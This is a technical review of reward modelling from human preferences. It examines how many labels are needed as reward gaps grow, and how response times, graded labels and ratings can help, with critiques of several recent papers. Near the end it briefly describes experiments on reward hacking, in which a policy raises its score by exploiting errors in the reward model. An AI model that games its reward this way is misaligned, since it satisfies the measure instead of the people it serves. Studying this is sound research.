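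| Method | Opponent | Main assumption | Growth in labels with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Reference policy | Small coverability constant | $R^2e^{4R}$, if $V_{\max}$ is proportional to R |
| Any method like XPO, worst case | Reference policy | Reference policy rarely gives good answers | At least $e^{R}$ |
| SE-POPO | Output of the previous run | Win probabilities linear in $d$ features | $R^7$, if $d$ does not depend on R |
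| Li and Yan, no KL penalty | Previous policy | One prompt, unrelated answers | $R^3$ |

### Rewards confined to the range from 0 to 1

Many papers, including the earlier analysis of greedy sampling, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and absorb κ into the constants of their bounds. Such a bound can look better than XPO's or SE-POPO's simply because it covers only problems with small reward gaps.

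Rescaling the rewards does not extend such a bound to larger gaps. Suppose rewards range from 0 to R in log-odds units and a researcher divides them all by R. The win probability becomes $\sigma(R\,\Delta')$, where $\Delta'$ is the rescaled gap. This multiplies the curve's slope by R, so its smallest slope rises from $1/\kappa$ to $R/\kappa$, which is still exponentially small in R.

Rescaling changes what counts as a small error. An error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes $0.1R$ in log-odds. If the target error $\varepsilon$ is a fixed fraction of the reward range, $\varepsilon^2$ grows like $R^2$, so SE-POPO's bound grows like $R^5$ and Li and Yan's like $R$. XPO's bound still grows like $e^{4R}$.

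Bounds that are exponential in $1/\beta$ for rewards up to 1, such as those cited in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, become exponential in $R/\beta$ for rewards up to $R$.

Developers also rescale rewards. Dividing a finished reward model's scores by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by 10. The policy stays closer to the reference policy, but the relative errors in the scores don't change.

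Forcing the reward model to keep its scores between 0 and 1 while it fits the labels is more harmful. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 5 and 10, and raters compare each neighbouring pair equally often. The best fit within the allowed range is about 0, 0.5 and 1. These scores have the right order and proportions, but they predict that the better answer in each of these pairs wins 62 per cent of the time, when it actually wins 99.3 per cent. If the true rewards were 0, 3 and 10, the best fit would be about 0, 0.4 and 1, so the proportions would be wrong too, and more labels would not correct them.

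## Using the time people take to choose

The methods so far use only which answer the rater chose. Annotation software can also record how long the rater took, and people usually decide faster when they clearly prefer one option. When the reward gap is large, raters already choose the higher-reward answer almost every time, so a larger gap barely changes their choices, but it may still shorten their response times. In the standard model of such decisions, if response times are recorded, the number of labels needed to measure a gap grows in proportion to the gap instead of exponentially.

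### The drift-diffusion model

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed the drift-diffusion model in 1978. It treats a decision as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. After time τ, the evidence in favour of the first answer is

$$W(\tau) = v\tau + B(\tau),$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance after time τ is τ. The drift $v$ is the difference in reward between the two answers. The rater picks the first answer if the evidence reaches a barrier at $a$, and the second if it reaches $-a$. A cautious rater has a high barrier, and so decides slowly but consistently.

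The choices in this model follow Bradley-Terry. The quantity $e^{-2vW(\tau)}$ starts at 1 and its expected value never changes. If $p$ is the chance that the evidence reaches the upper barrier first, then

$$p\,e^{-2av} + (1-p)\,e^{2av} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \sigma(2av),$$

so the reward gap in log-odds is $\Delta = 2av$.

The times follow from a similar argument. Let $Y$ be 1 if the rater picks the first answer and −1 otherwise, and let $T$ be the time the decision takes. The evidence at the end is $aY$, and its expected value is the drift multiplied by the expected time. Therefore

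$$a\,\mathbb{E}[Y] = v\,\mathbb{E}[T] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = a\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

With the barrier at 1, the drift equals the mean choice divided by the mean response time. Sawarni and colleagues build their method on this identity. When the answers are equally good, the mean time is $T_0 = a^2$, so in log-odds the identity becomes

$$\Delta = 2\,T_0\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

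Suppose people take 10 seconds on average to choose between two options with equal rewards. They then take an average of 2 seconds when the rewards differ by 10, and 1 second when they differ by 20. The mean time halves between these two gaps, while the probability of choosing the better option barely changes (from 99.995 to 99.9999998 per cent).

### How many labels the times save

If someone watches a Brownian motion for a total time $S$, they can estimate its drift with a variance of $1/S$. They need only the end point and the duration, which together contain all the path's information about the drift. With $n$ labels on one pair and a mean time $t$ per label, the variance is therefore about $1/(nt)$.

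A pair with a drift of 5 and a barrier of 1 has a gap of 10 in log-odds. The mean time is 0.2, so the variance of the drift estimated using response times is about $5/n$. The variance is about $5{,}500/n$ when the drift is estimated from the choices alone. Both variances are four times as large in log-odds. The table gives the number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.5 in log-odds when the developer knows the barrier.

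| Gap Δ | Mean time (tie = 1) | Labels, choices only | Labels, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 38 | 21 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 602 | 41 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 88,000 | 80 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1.9 billion | 160 |

Whatever the gap in reward between two options, raters have to spend the same total time deciding. That total equals the time they would take to make 16 choices between options with equal reward. Large gaps take more labels only because each decision is shorter.

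Using the times also prevents infinite estimates. If one answer wins all 80 comparisons, the choices alone put no upper limit on the gap, but the estimate from the identity is $2T_0$ divided by the average time, which is finite.

### Why the simple loss is fragile

With many labels on one pair, a developer can average the choices and the times and divide. Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, so the developer has to fit a model of the mean time, $\hat t(x)$, across all pairs. The obvious way to use it is to minimise

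$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - r(x)\,\hat t(x))^2\big],$$

where $r(x)$ is the drift for the pair $x$, with the barrier at 1. If the reward model is flexible enough to fit each pair, this loss gives an estimate of $r\,t/\hat t$, where $r$ and $t$ are the true values. An estimate of the mean time that is 10 per cent too low therefore makes the drift 11 per cent too high. The time model is also hard to fit, because $t(x) = \tanh(r(x))/r(x)$ is a curved function of the features even when the reward is linear.

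Sawarni and colleagues add a correction that uses a preliminary estimate of the drift, $\tilde r(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y - (T - \hat t(x))\,\tilde r(x) - r(x)\,\hat t(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

If $\hat t$ is too low, the recorded times exceed it on average, and the middle term compensates. Solving for the best $r$ on a single pair gives

$$\hat r - r = \frac{(\tilde r - r)(\hat t - t)}{\hat t}.$$

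The error now depends on the product of the errors in the two preliminary estimates, so it disappears if either estimate is right. For example, if the true drift is 5 and the true mean time is 0.2, but the preliminary estimates are 4 and 0.18, the simple loss gives a drift of 5.56 and the corrected loss gives 5.11. Statisticians call such a loss Neyman-orthogonal, meaning that small errors in the preliminary estimates have no first-order effect on the final one.

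To use the method, a developer splits the data, fits the two preliminary models on one half and minimises the corrected loss on the other. Sawarni and colleagues also describe cross-fitting, which holds out each part of the data in turn. They suggest adapting the method to DPO by using the scaled log-ratio of a DPO-trained policy as the preliminary reward, but leave this to future work.

### The variance for a linear reward

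For a linear reward $r(x) = \theta^\top x$, where $x$ is the difference in features, the orthogonal loss gives weights whose variance in large samples is

$$\frac1n\,A^{-1}B\,A^{-1}, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}\big[t(x)^2\,xx^\top\big], \quad B = \mathbb{E}\big[t(x)^3\,xx^\top\big].$$

(The paper gives $A^{-2}B$, which is the same only if the two matrices commute.) As the gaps grow, $t(x)$ shrinks only like one over the drift, while the information in the choices shrinks exponentially. Sawarni and colleagues prove that this variance is never larger than that of logistic regression on the choices, and that with a single pair this variance equals $1/(nt)$, the lowest variance any unbiased estimator can have.

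The advantage is much smaller when pairs share features and some of them are close. Suppose there is one feature, and half the pairs have a gap of 20 and half have a gap of 2. The close pairs determine the feature's weight, so choices alone estimate the gap of 20 with a variance of about $1{,}900/n$. Adding times reduces this by a factor of 11, to about $170/n$. Weighting each pair by $1/t(x)$ would reduce it further, to about $74/n$, because the current loss underweights the distant pairs. Times save an exponential number of labels only when the dataset has no close pairs from which to learn the weights.

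The variance formula also assumes that the preliminary estimates are already accurate. The error in $\hat t$ has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and the product of the two estimates' errors has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. If the preliminary drift comes from logistic regression on the choices, its error can still grow exponentially with the size of the reward gap, and the theorem doesn't give the number of labels needed before the formula applies.

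A separate regression on the recorded times avoids most of this difficulty, because an accurate $\hat t$ makes up for a poor $\tilde r$. Sawarni and colleagues also allow a shortcut that computes $\hat t$ from the preliminary drift as $\tanh(\tilde r)/\tilde r$, so an error in $\tilde r$ also causes an error in $\hat t$. Suppose the true gap is 10 and the preliminary estimate is 5.3, which is what Firth's correction gives after 100 unanimous labels. With plenty of data in the second stage, the shortcut raises the estimate to 7.8, and repeating it gives 9.5 and then almost 10. But if the preliminary estimate is 24, the next one is −9.6, which reverses the preference. The shortcut therefore needs a first stage that avoids large overestimates, which unregularised logistic regression can easily produce.

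### Experiments with simulated times

Sawarni and colleagues first tested linear rewards with 5 and 10 features. They drew options at random from a sphere, increased the length of the weight vector, and simulated choices and decision times with the drift-diffusion model. The error of logistic regression rose rapidly with this length, as the theory predicts, and the orthogonal loss did best throughout. This experiment directly tests how the error depends on the size of the reward, which most of the bandit and language-model experiments do not.

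They then used randomly generated three-layer neural networks as the true rewards. The orthogonal loss again had the lowest error. In a version where the learner did not know the barrier, they trained on 2,000 comparisons and raised the barrier from 0.5 to 2.5, which multiplies every gap in log-odds by five. At the highest barrier, the mean squared error was 20.2 for logistic regression, 13.2 for the simple loss and 10.1 for the orthogonal loss. The regret from choosing the option with the higher estimated reward was 0.376, 0.317 and 0.309 respectively. The orthogonal loss halved the squared error of logistic regression but reduced regret by only 18 per cent, probably because choosing between two options requires knowing only which has the higher reward.

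The third experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of images generated from text prompts. The reward model was a four-layer network that took numerical summaries of the prompt and the image from CLIP, an image-and-text model. An existing reward model, PickScore, supplied the true rewards, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the times, so the experiment did not use the real human preferences available for Pick-a-Pic. The orthogonal loss had clearly lower error and regret than the other two. This shows that the method works with realistic images and a neural network when the time model is exactly right, but it does not show that human response times follow that model.

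### Reading time

Response time includes time that people don't spend deciding, such as the time they take to read the two answers before comparing them. Psychologists call this the non-decision time, and the identity holds only after subtracting it from the response time.

Non-decision time is short and fairly constant for simple stimuli. Xing analyses 31,854 decisions by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The mean response time fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference, where the pooled choices imply a gap of about 3.4 in log-odds. The drift-diffusion model predicts that a decision at this gap takes 55 per cent as long as a tie. This matches the recorded times if non-decision time was about 0.4 seconds per response, which is plausible for such a task.

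Decision times are harder to measure for long answers, because the reading time has to be subtracted. Suppose that reading takes 60 seconds, and that deciding takes another 10 seconds when the answers are equally good and 2 seconds when the gap is 10. A developer who subtracts 59 seconds for reading will get decision times of 11 and 3 seconds, and will estimate the gap as 7.3. Subtracting 61 seconds gives an estimate of 18, and subtracting 62 gives infinity. Decisions at large gaps are so short that an error of less than 2 per cent in the reading time can make the estimate badly wrong.

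A wrong non-decision time seems to cause a first-order error in the drift estimated with Sawarni and colleagues' loss, although they state that the loss is only second-order sensitive to it. Orthogonality protects against errors in the fitted time model when the recorded times are correct. A wrong non-decision time shifts the recorded times too, and if the time model is fitted to them, the shift cancels in the correction term $T - \hat t$. For a shift of ε, the estimated drift becomes $r\,t/(t+\varepsilon)$, the same error that the simple loss makes.

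Random variation in reading time does less damage if the developer knows the mean reading time. In the example, a standard deviation of 3 seconds raises the number of labels needed at a gap of 10 from 80 to about 980, and a standard deviation of 10 seconds raises it to about 10,000, still far below the 88,000 needed with choices alone. At a gap of 5, however, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, using the ratio of mean choice to mean time requires about 680 labels, more than the 602 needed with choices alone.

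A developer could estimate reading time from close pairs, where the choices measure the reward gap well, and apply that estimate to distant pairs. This works only if reading time doesn't depend on the gap. But raters may stop reading a bad answer after one sentence, and a long answer takes longer to read whether or not it is better. Asking raters to read both answers before a timer starts would help, although many would decide while reading.

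### Unknown barriers

Raters also differ in how cautious they are. Suppose two raters both have a drift of 2.5, but the first has a barrier of 1 and the second a barrier of 0.5. The first picks the better answer 99.3 per cent of the time and takes 0.39 units of time on average. The second picks it 92 per cent of the time and takes 0.17 units on average. A developer who assumes a barrier of 1 for both would estimate gaps of 5 and 10, so the less cautious rater would appear to have the stronger preference.

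If everyone shares one unknown barrier, choices and response times together still identify the reward up to a constant factor. Sawarni and colleagues give a second orthogonal loss for this case and argue that the factor does not matter for standard uses of human feedback. The factor affects the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, but a developer can tune β to compensate.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate the shared barrier from the fastest responses. They average $e^{-\lambda T}$ over all responses for a large number λ, which makes slow responses count for almost nothing. How rare very fast responses are depends mainly on how far away the barrier is and hardly at all on the drift, so

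$$\frac{-\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda T}]}{\sqrt{2\lambda}} \;\to\; a \qquad \text{as } \lambda \to \infty.$$

The estimate converges slowly, because λ may grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of labels. Combining the results for λ and 4λ removes the largest part of the error. The method also needs precise timing of the fastest choices. If a constant reading time remains in the data, the estimated barrier grows without limit as λ increases.

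### Raters who disagree

Echenique and colleagues mainly aim to handle raters who have different preferences. Suppose that half the raters have a gap of 6 in favour of the first answer and the other half have a gap of 2 in favour of the second, so the average gap is 2 in favour of the first. Pooling the choices gives a win rate of 55.8 per cent and a Bradley-Terry estimate of only 0.23, however many labels there are, because the sigmoid compresses the stronger preference more than the weaker one. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives 0.43, which is still well below the true average.

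Their solution weights each choice according to how long it took, before averaging. They prove that exactly one smooth weighting recovers the average drift for every possible mix of preferences. With the barrier at 1, a decision that takes 0.2 units of time gets a weight of about 4, one that takes 0.5 gets 1, and one that takes 2 gets only 0.004. If all raters agree and the drift is 5, the variance of this estimate is about $7/n$, compared with $5/n$ for the simple ratio, so allowing for mixed preferences adds only about 40% to the variance. But the estimate relies heavily on the fastest responses, which include accidental clicks.

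The same distortion limits any method that uses only choices. Echenique and colleagues cite a lower bound by Gölz and colleagues, which shows that even with unlimited data, such a method can select an option with a much lower average utility than the best one. If one unit of utility corresponds to 10 log-odds, the best option's average utility can be as much as 5 times that of the selected option. This ratio approaches 1 if the method also uses the time people take to choose and its model is correct.

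The tests on simulated data used a mean gap of only about 0.6 in log-odds, so they concern disagreement more than saturation. The real data came from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a small payment today and a larger one up to a year later. The researchers fitted a reward to each person, averaged the weights, and then tried to recover that average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the direction of the estimated weights was about 3.6 degrees from the target when they used times and about 6.5 degrees with choices alone. Because these angles measure only direction, the comparison does not test the overall size of the reward.

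Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a model that reads a few of a new person's choices and predicts the next one without retraining. They prove that choices alone can leave a permanent error for people unlike those in the training data. The proof covers only a transformer with one simplified attention layer, which applies a fixed linear map to an average of the choices, so it does not establish the fundamental limit of binary labels that they claim. Ordinary logistic regression on the new person's choices would find the right weights with enough labels. When the model also uses response times, the average becomes linear in the weights, so the fixed map is enough. The method needs several people with the same preferences to answer each question, because it averages their choices and their times before dividing one average by the other.

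In a simulation with GPT-2, a small language model, adding response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar preferences from 69.4 to 87.5 per cent but lowered it on familiar ones from 92.5 to 90.5 per cent. Sun and colleagues also used real data from 42 people who chose between gambles on two foods. After 16 example choices, adding response times raised accuracy on new people from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent.

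Li, Zhang and colleagues used the same food data earlier, in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024). Their learner chooses which questions to ask and estimates linear rewards from choices and response times. They found that using response times made learning considerably more efficient. Sawarni and colleagues point out that the earlier paper's guarantee for each question depends on how often people answer that question, so it doesn't suit a large dataset in which every pair appears once.

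### Ranking decisions by speed

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid the drift-diffusion model and use only the order of the times. They group comparisons that should be similar apart from the strength of preference, for example those by the same annotator, and rank each group from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to give larger gaps to the faster decisions. For two comparisons with fitted gaps $s_1$ and $s_2$ in favour of the winners, the first of them faster, the likelihood is

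$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which comes last in every ranking. It pushes the fitted gaps toward positive values, so that the winner scores higher than the loser. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix labels with and without times.

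Under this likelihood, a comparison with a gap of 10 ranks above one with a gap of 8 about 88 per cent of the time, so the ranking is informative even though the choices are not. Under the drift-diffusion model, though, the decision at the larger gap would be faster only about 60 per cent of the time, so ResponseRank would underestimate the difference between large gaps. This happens because the method relies only on the assumption that faster decisions mean stronger preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore evaluate the relative sizes of the gaps, not their sizes in log-odds.

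In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched the final performance of the Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. A method that fitted response times directly but ignored the differences in speed did worse than using choices alone.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the method on MultiPref, which includes real response times from 227 crowdworkers who compared answers from language models. Using these times did not improve the reward model. The crowdworkers also had to rate several aspects of the answers and justify their choices, which probably hid any link between time and strength of preference. Ranking comparisons by how many of four annotators agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3 percentage points. But agreement comes from choices, so it saturates too, and four unanimous labels are the same whether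 the gap in reward is 5 or 10.

| Real response times | People | Choice | Effect of using times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing | 25 | Angles of bars | Times reveal the size of the difference |
| Echenique and colleagues | 98 | Money now or later | Better estimate of average preferences |
| Sun and colleagues | 42 | Gambles on foods | Better predictions for new people |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | 227 | Language-model answers | No improvement |

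The only one of these datasets that resembles the training data for a language model is the one where times did not help.

### Inattention

A rater may also miss the difference between two answers. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. Both produce choices near 50 per cent. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

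$$\eta + \beta_{\text{att}}\,\Delta^*,$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the gap that a fully attentive rater would perceive, $\beta_{\text{att}}$ is the rater's attention and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the first answer. In the data on tilted bars, the sensitivity of people's choices to the same difference varied sixfold. A reward model that ignored this would give different gaps depending on who labelled the pair.

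Xing suggests that response times can separate a near-tie from a large difference that the rater has not noticed. In the bar data, a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while a response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. This shows that times contain information about differences people can see, but not that they reveal differences people miss. In the drift-diffusion model, if inattention lowers the drift, a rater who overlooks a serious error accumulates no evidence about it and takes as long as they would for a real tie. Times can identify only inattention that lowers the barrier, which makes people answer quickly and inconsistently.

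The effect of occasional lapses depends on how long they last. Suppose the true gap is 10, the developer knows how long ties take, and 10 per cent of responses are random clicks that take a tenth as long as a tie. In the limit of many labels, choices alone give an estimate of 2.9, whereas the ratio of mean choice to mean time gives 9.5, because the clicks reduce both means and their effects nearly cancel. Long pauses cause a larger error in the ratio. If raters always choose correctly, but 1 per cent of responses include an interruption and take ten times as long as a tie, the ratio gives only 6.7. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times in part of their analysis, mainly because their proofs need bounded values, and a cap would also limit this error.

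### If the time model is wrong

The saving comes from one feature of the drift-diffusion model, which is that the mean time keeps falling in proportion to $1/\Delta$ at large gaps. Let $m(\Delta)$ be the mean time for some other model. The information about the gap in an average of the times is then about

$$\frac{m'(\Delta)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

per label. In the drift-diffusion model this is $1/(2\Delta)$ at large gaps. If people instead had a minimum response time, and the mean approached it like $e^{-\Delta}$ while the variance stayed constant, the number of labels would grow like $e^{2\Delta}$. The times would saturate faster than the choices.

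If the mean time does keep falling but the developer has the wrong formula for it, the estimate quickly becomes precise but settles on the wrong value. In the example with 59 seconds of reading time, a few hundred labels would give an estimate of 7.3 with a small standard error, when the gap is really 10. Detecting the mistake from choices on the same pair would take thousands of labels, because at a gap of 7.3 the worse answer wins about once in 1,500 comparisons. Even 5,000 labels would be expected to contain only three or four upsets. A chain of close comparisons, where one exists, needs fewer labels to check the estimate. The four-link chain described earlier measures a gap of 10 with about 900 labels and does not use the times.

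## Graded labels and judges with different noise

Response times are an indirect measure of how strongly annotators prefer an answer. Annotators can also state the strength of their preference by choosing a label such as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". When the gap between two answers is large, annotators nearly always pick the same winner, but they may still disagree about whether it is "better" or "much better". How often they disagree about the label depends on the size of the gap.

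### Cut-points along the gap scale

The usual model for such labels is the ordered logit. It assumes that an annotator perceives the true gap Δ plus random noise, and chooses a label according to where the result falls between fixed cut-points. Suppose there are four labels and the cut-points are −4, 0 and 4. A perceived gap above 4 means that A is "much better" than B, one between 0 and 4 means "better", and the two labels on the other side mirror these. If the noise has a logistic distribution, then

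$$P(\text{perceived gap} > c) = \sigma(\Delta - c).$$

At $c = 0$ this is the Bradley-Terry model, so merging the two labels on each side gives the ordinary binary choice. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) credits Alan Agresti with adapting such models to comparisons in 1992.

At a gap of 5, annotators call A "much better" 73 per cent of the time and "better" 26 per cent of the time, and prefer B only 0.7 per cent of the time. A binary label can only reveal the size of the gap through those rare upsets, whereas a graded label also reveals it through the common split between "better" and "much better". If label $k$ covers perceived gaps from $c_k$ to $c_{k+1}$ and has probability $p_k$, the information per label is

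$$I(\Delta) = \sum_k p_k\,\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta-c_k) - \sigma(\Delta-c_{k+1})\big)^2 .$$

At a gap of 5 this is 0.197, about 30 times the 0.0066 for a binary choice. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) proves that maximum likelihood estimates are approximately normal in large samples for a four-outcome model like this one. The table gives the number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.5.

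| Gap Δ | Binary labels | Graded labels, cut-points −4, 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 2 | 38 | 22 |
| 5 | 602 | 20 |
| 8 | 11,900 | 230 |
| 10 | 88,000 | 1,600 |
| 15 | 13 million | 240,000 |

The cut-point at 4 works like an extra answer in a chain, 4 points better than B. Once the gap Δ is well beyond 4, almost every label is "much better", and the labels saturate again. A graded label is then about as informative as a binary label at a gap of Δ − 4. The last cut-point therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, but that number still grows exponentially with Δ.

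If the scale also had cut-points at −8 and 8, a gap of 10 would require only 38 labels. If annotators could report the perceived gap exactly, 12 labels would be enough at any gap. But for a cut-point to be at 8, annotators would have to use the strongest label only half the time on pairs where they would choose the weaker answer once in 3,000 comparisons. People probably start saying "much better" at much smaller gaps.

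Even letting judges declare a tie helps, because ties are more common than upsets at large gaps. How much it helps depends on how ties are modeled. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes two classical models. The Rao-Kupper model is an ordered logit with two symmetric cut-points. Davidson's model makes the probability of a tie proportional to $e^{(r_1+r_2)/2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards, and keeps Bradley-Terry for comparisons that don't end in a tie. Suppose that a third of comparisons between equally good answers are ties, and that the developer knows this. Measuring a gap of 10 then takes about 44,000 labels under Rao-Kupper and 2,300 under Davidson. Davidson's model needs fewer because its ties become rarer only like $e^{-\Delta/2}$, which halves the exponent in the number of labels needed.

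### When the cut-points are unknown

The saving depends on knowing the cut-points. If a developer has only the labels on one pair with a gap of 5, and must also estimate the outer cut-points, assuming they are symmetric, the information about the gap falls from 0.197 to 0.0068, barely more than a binary choice gives. For example, if 73 per cent of the labels are "much better", the gap could be 5 with a cut-point at 4, or 8 with a cut-point at 7, and only the labels that favour the worse response can distinguish the two cases.

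Other pairs can provide the missing information if annotators use the same cut-points for all of them, so that "much better" means the same thing for a poem as for a proof. About 390 labels on a pair with a gap of 2 would estimate the outer cut-point with a standard error of 0.2. Any error in the cut-point shifts the estimate of a large gap by almost the same amount, however many labels the pair with the large gap has. This calibration also assumes that the noise is logistic.

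Annotators may also have different cut-points. Suppose the developer assumes a cut-point of 4, but one annotator says "much better" from 2 upwards. That annotator's labels make a gap of 5 look like 7. If half the annotators have a cut-point at 2 and half at 6, the pooled labels make a gap of 5 look like 4.5 and a gap of 10 look like 8.7. Estimating a separate cut-point for each annotator would fix this, but only if each annotator labels enough pairs.

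### HelpSteer2-Preference and its losses

In practice, developers have often used strength labels without modelling cut-points. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released a dataset in which three to five annotators judged most pairs on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

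Agreement on the raw labels was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar labels, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped pairs on which even those three labels were far apart, and the 22 per cent whose average rounded to zero. This raised agreement to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. The filtering probably removed many mistakes, but it also tends to discard a lone vote for the other answer, and such votes keep large fitted gaps finite.

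They then compared three losses. With $\hat\Delta$ the fitted gap in favour of the winner and $m$ equal to 1, 2 or 3 for the three strengths, these are

$$\underbrace{-\log\sigma(\hat\Delta)}_{\text{regular}}, \qquad \underbrace{-\log\sigma(\hat\Delta - m)}_{\text{margin}}, \qquad \underbrace{-m\log\sigma(\hat\Delta)}_{\text{scaled}} .$$

The Llama 2 paper introduced the margin loss. Wang and colleagues proposed the scaled loss. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better answer the higher reward.

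| Loss | Trained from scratch | Started from a model of helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The ratings model scored 93.0 on its own, so only the scaled loss improved on its starting point. But RewardBench only tests which of two answers a model ranks higher, so none of these scores show whether a loss measures the size of the gap correctly.

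The scaled loss only changes how much each example counts, so it does not measure gaps. Wang and colleagues compare it to sampling strong preferences repeatedly. If every label on a pair is "much better", the best fitted gap is still infinite. If gradient descent adjusts the gap directly, a weight of 3 adds about 1.1 (the logarithm of 3) to the gap reached after a given number of steps. When some labels disagree, the fit depends on weights that the developer made up. In the four-label example at a gap of 5, weights of 1 and 2 give a fitted gap of 5.5, and weights of 1 and 3 give 5.9.

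With the margin loss, the developer's choice of margin affects the fitted reward gap more directly. If annotators describe every win as "much better" and the margin for that label is 3, a true gap of 5 becomes a fitted gap of 8. The margins may still improve the ranking of answers by forcing the network to separate strongly preferred answers from the rest.

Another approach replaces each strength with a probability. One set of values runs from 65 per cent for the weakest preference to 95 per cent for the strongest. This makes the fitted gaps finite, from 0.6 to 2.9, but the developer chooses these numbers too. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) suggests that annotation guidelines should attach a number to each label, such as 70 per cent to "slightly better", and assumes that annotators' answers are right on average. This is reasonable for close pairs, but at a gap of 5, an error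 of half a percentage point in the stated probability changes the gap to 4.4 or 6.4.

### Fitting the cut-points together with the rewards

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordered logit as the loss and learns the cut-points during training. With cut-points at 0 and 4, a single label of "better" is most likely when the reward gap is 2, so it discourages larger gaps as well as smaller ones. Only the outermost labels still push the size of the gap toward infinity.

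However, their first theorem shows that the overall size of the rewards can remain undetermined. If the network fits every training label correctly, multiplying all rewards and cut-points by the same number above 1 always reduces the loss. The labels then measure gaps relative to the cut-points, but not in log-odds. In their experiments, both the rewards and the cut-points kept growing without a penalty on large cut-points. The researchers add this penalty to stop the growth, so the final size of the rewards depends on the strength of the penalty.

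They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets with graded labels, and tested all of them on two benchmarks. They compared the version of their method with symmetric cut-points against two other versions and against margin, scaled and probability losses. It had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 comparisons and tied for last place in one. This advantage is modest, and it is uncertain because all runs used a single random seed.

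The evidence on strength of preference is better. On 448 held-out pairs, the model predicted the exact label 30 per cent of the time and came within one level 73 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead fitted cut-points to reward models that were already trained, the best results were 16 and 49 per cent. They also report that the average ranking error was 87 per cent smaller than with ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Some of that reduction may come from the penalty, since dividing every reward by ten would shrink the errors by 90 per cent without correcting any of them.

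Afsharrad and colleagues also tested shifting labels by one level, and the benchmark scores hardly changed even when they shifted every label. The learned cut-points can adjust for a habit that all annotators share, but this test doesn't show that they can adjust for differences between annotators.

### Ratings of single answers

Annotators can also rate each answer separately, and a developer can then subtract one rating from the other. In the HelpSteer2 data, 93 per cent of strong preferences were for pairs whose helpfulness ratings differed by 3 or 4 on a five-point scale. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal ratings. So comparisons are better at detecting small differences between answers. When the winner is obvious, ratings can still reflect the size of the difference, until they reach the ends of their scale.

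Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network with two small output layers on both comparisons and ratings. One layer learns from comparisons with the logistic loss, and the other learns to predict ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence with a squared-error loss. They prove that, under certain conditions, an answer's average predicted rating is at least $c\,r - \varepsilon$, where $r$ is its comparison-based reward and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. This is only a lower limit, and $\varepsilon$ may be large, so it doesn't convert rewards into ratings or fix their scale.

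Their experiments concern reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model. They used prompts unlike the training data and judged the results with a larger reward model. The joint model did better than the alternatives, both in reinforcement learning and when choosing the best of up to 405 answers. In the second test, averaging two separately trained models did worse than using a plain comparison model, so the shared network seems to matter. Neither test measured how accurate the reward gaps were.

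*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) gives each answer a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. The method learns from binary rather than graded comparisons, and training pushes winners towards the top rating and losers towards the bottom. The fixed scale keeps the scores finite, but it does not show how much better one answer is than another. If the model is certain of both ratings, the better answer wins with probability 1 whether the ratings are adjacent or at opposite ends of the scale.

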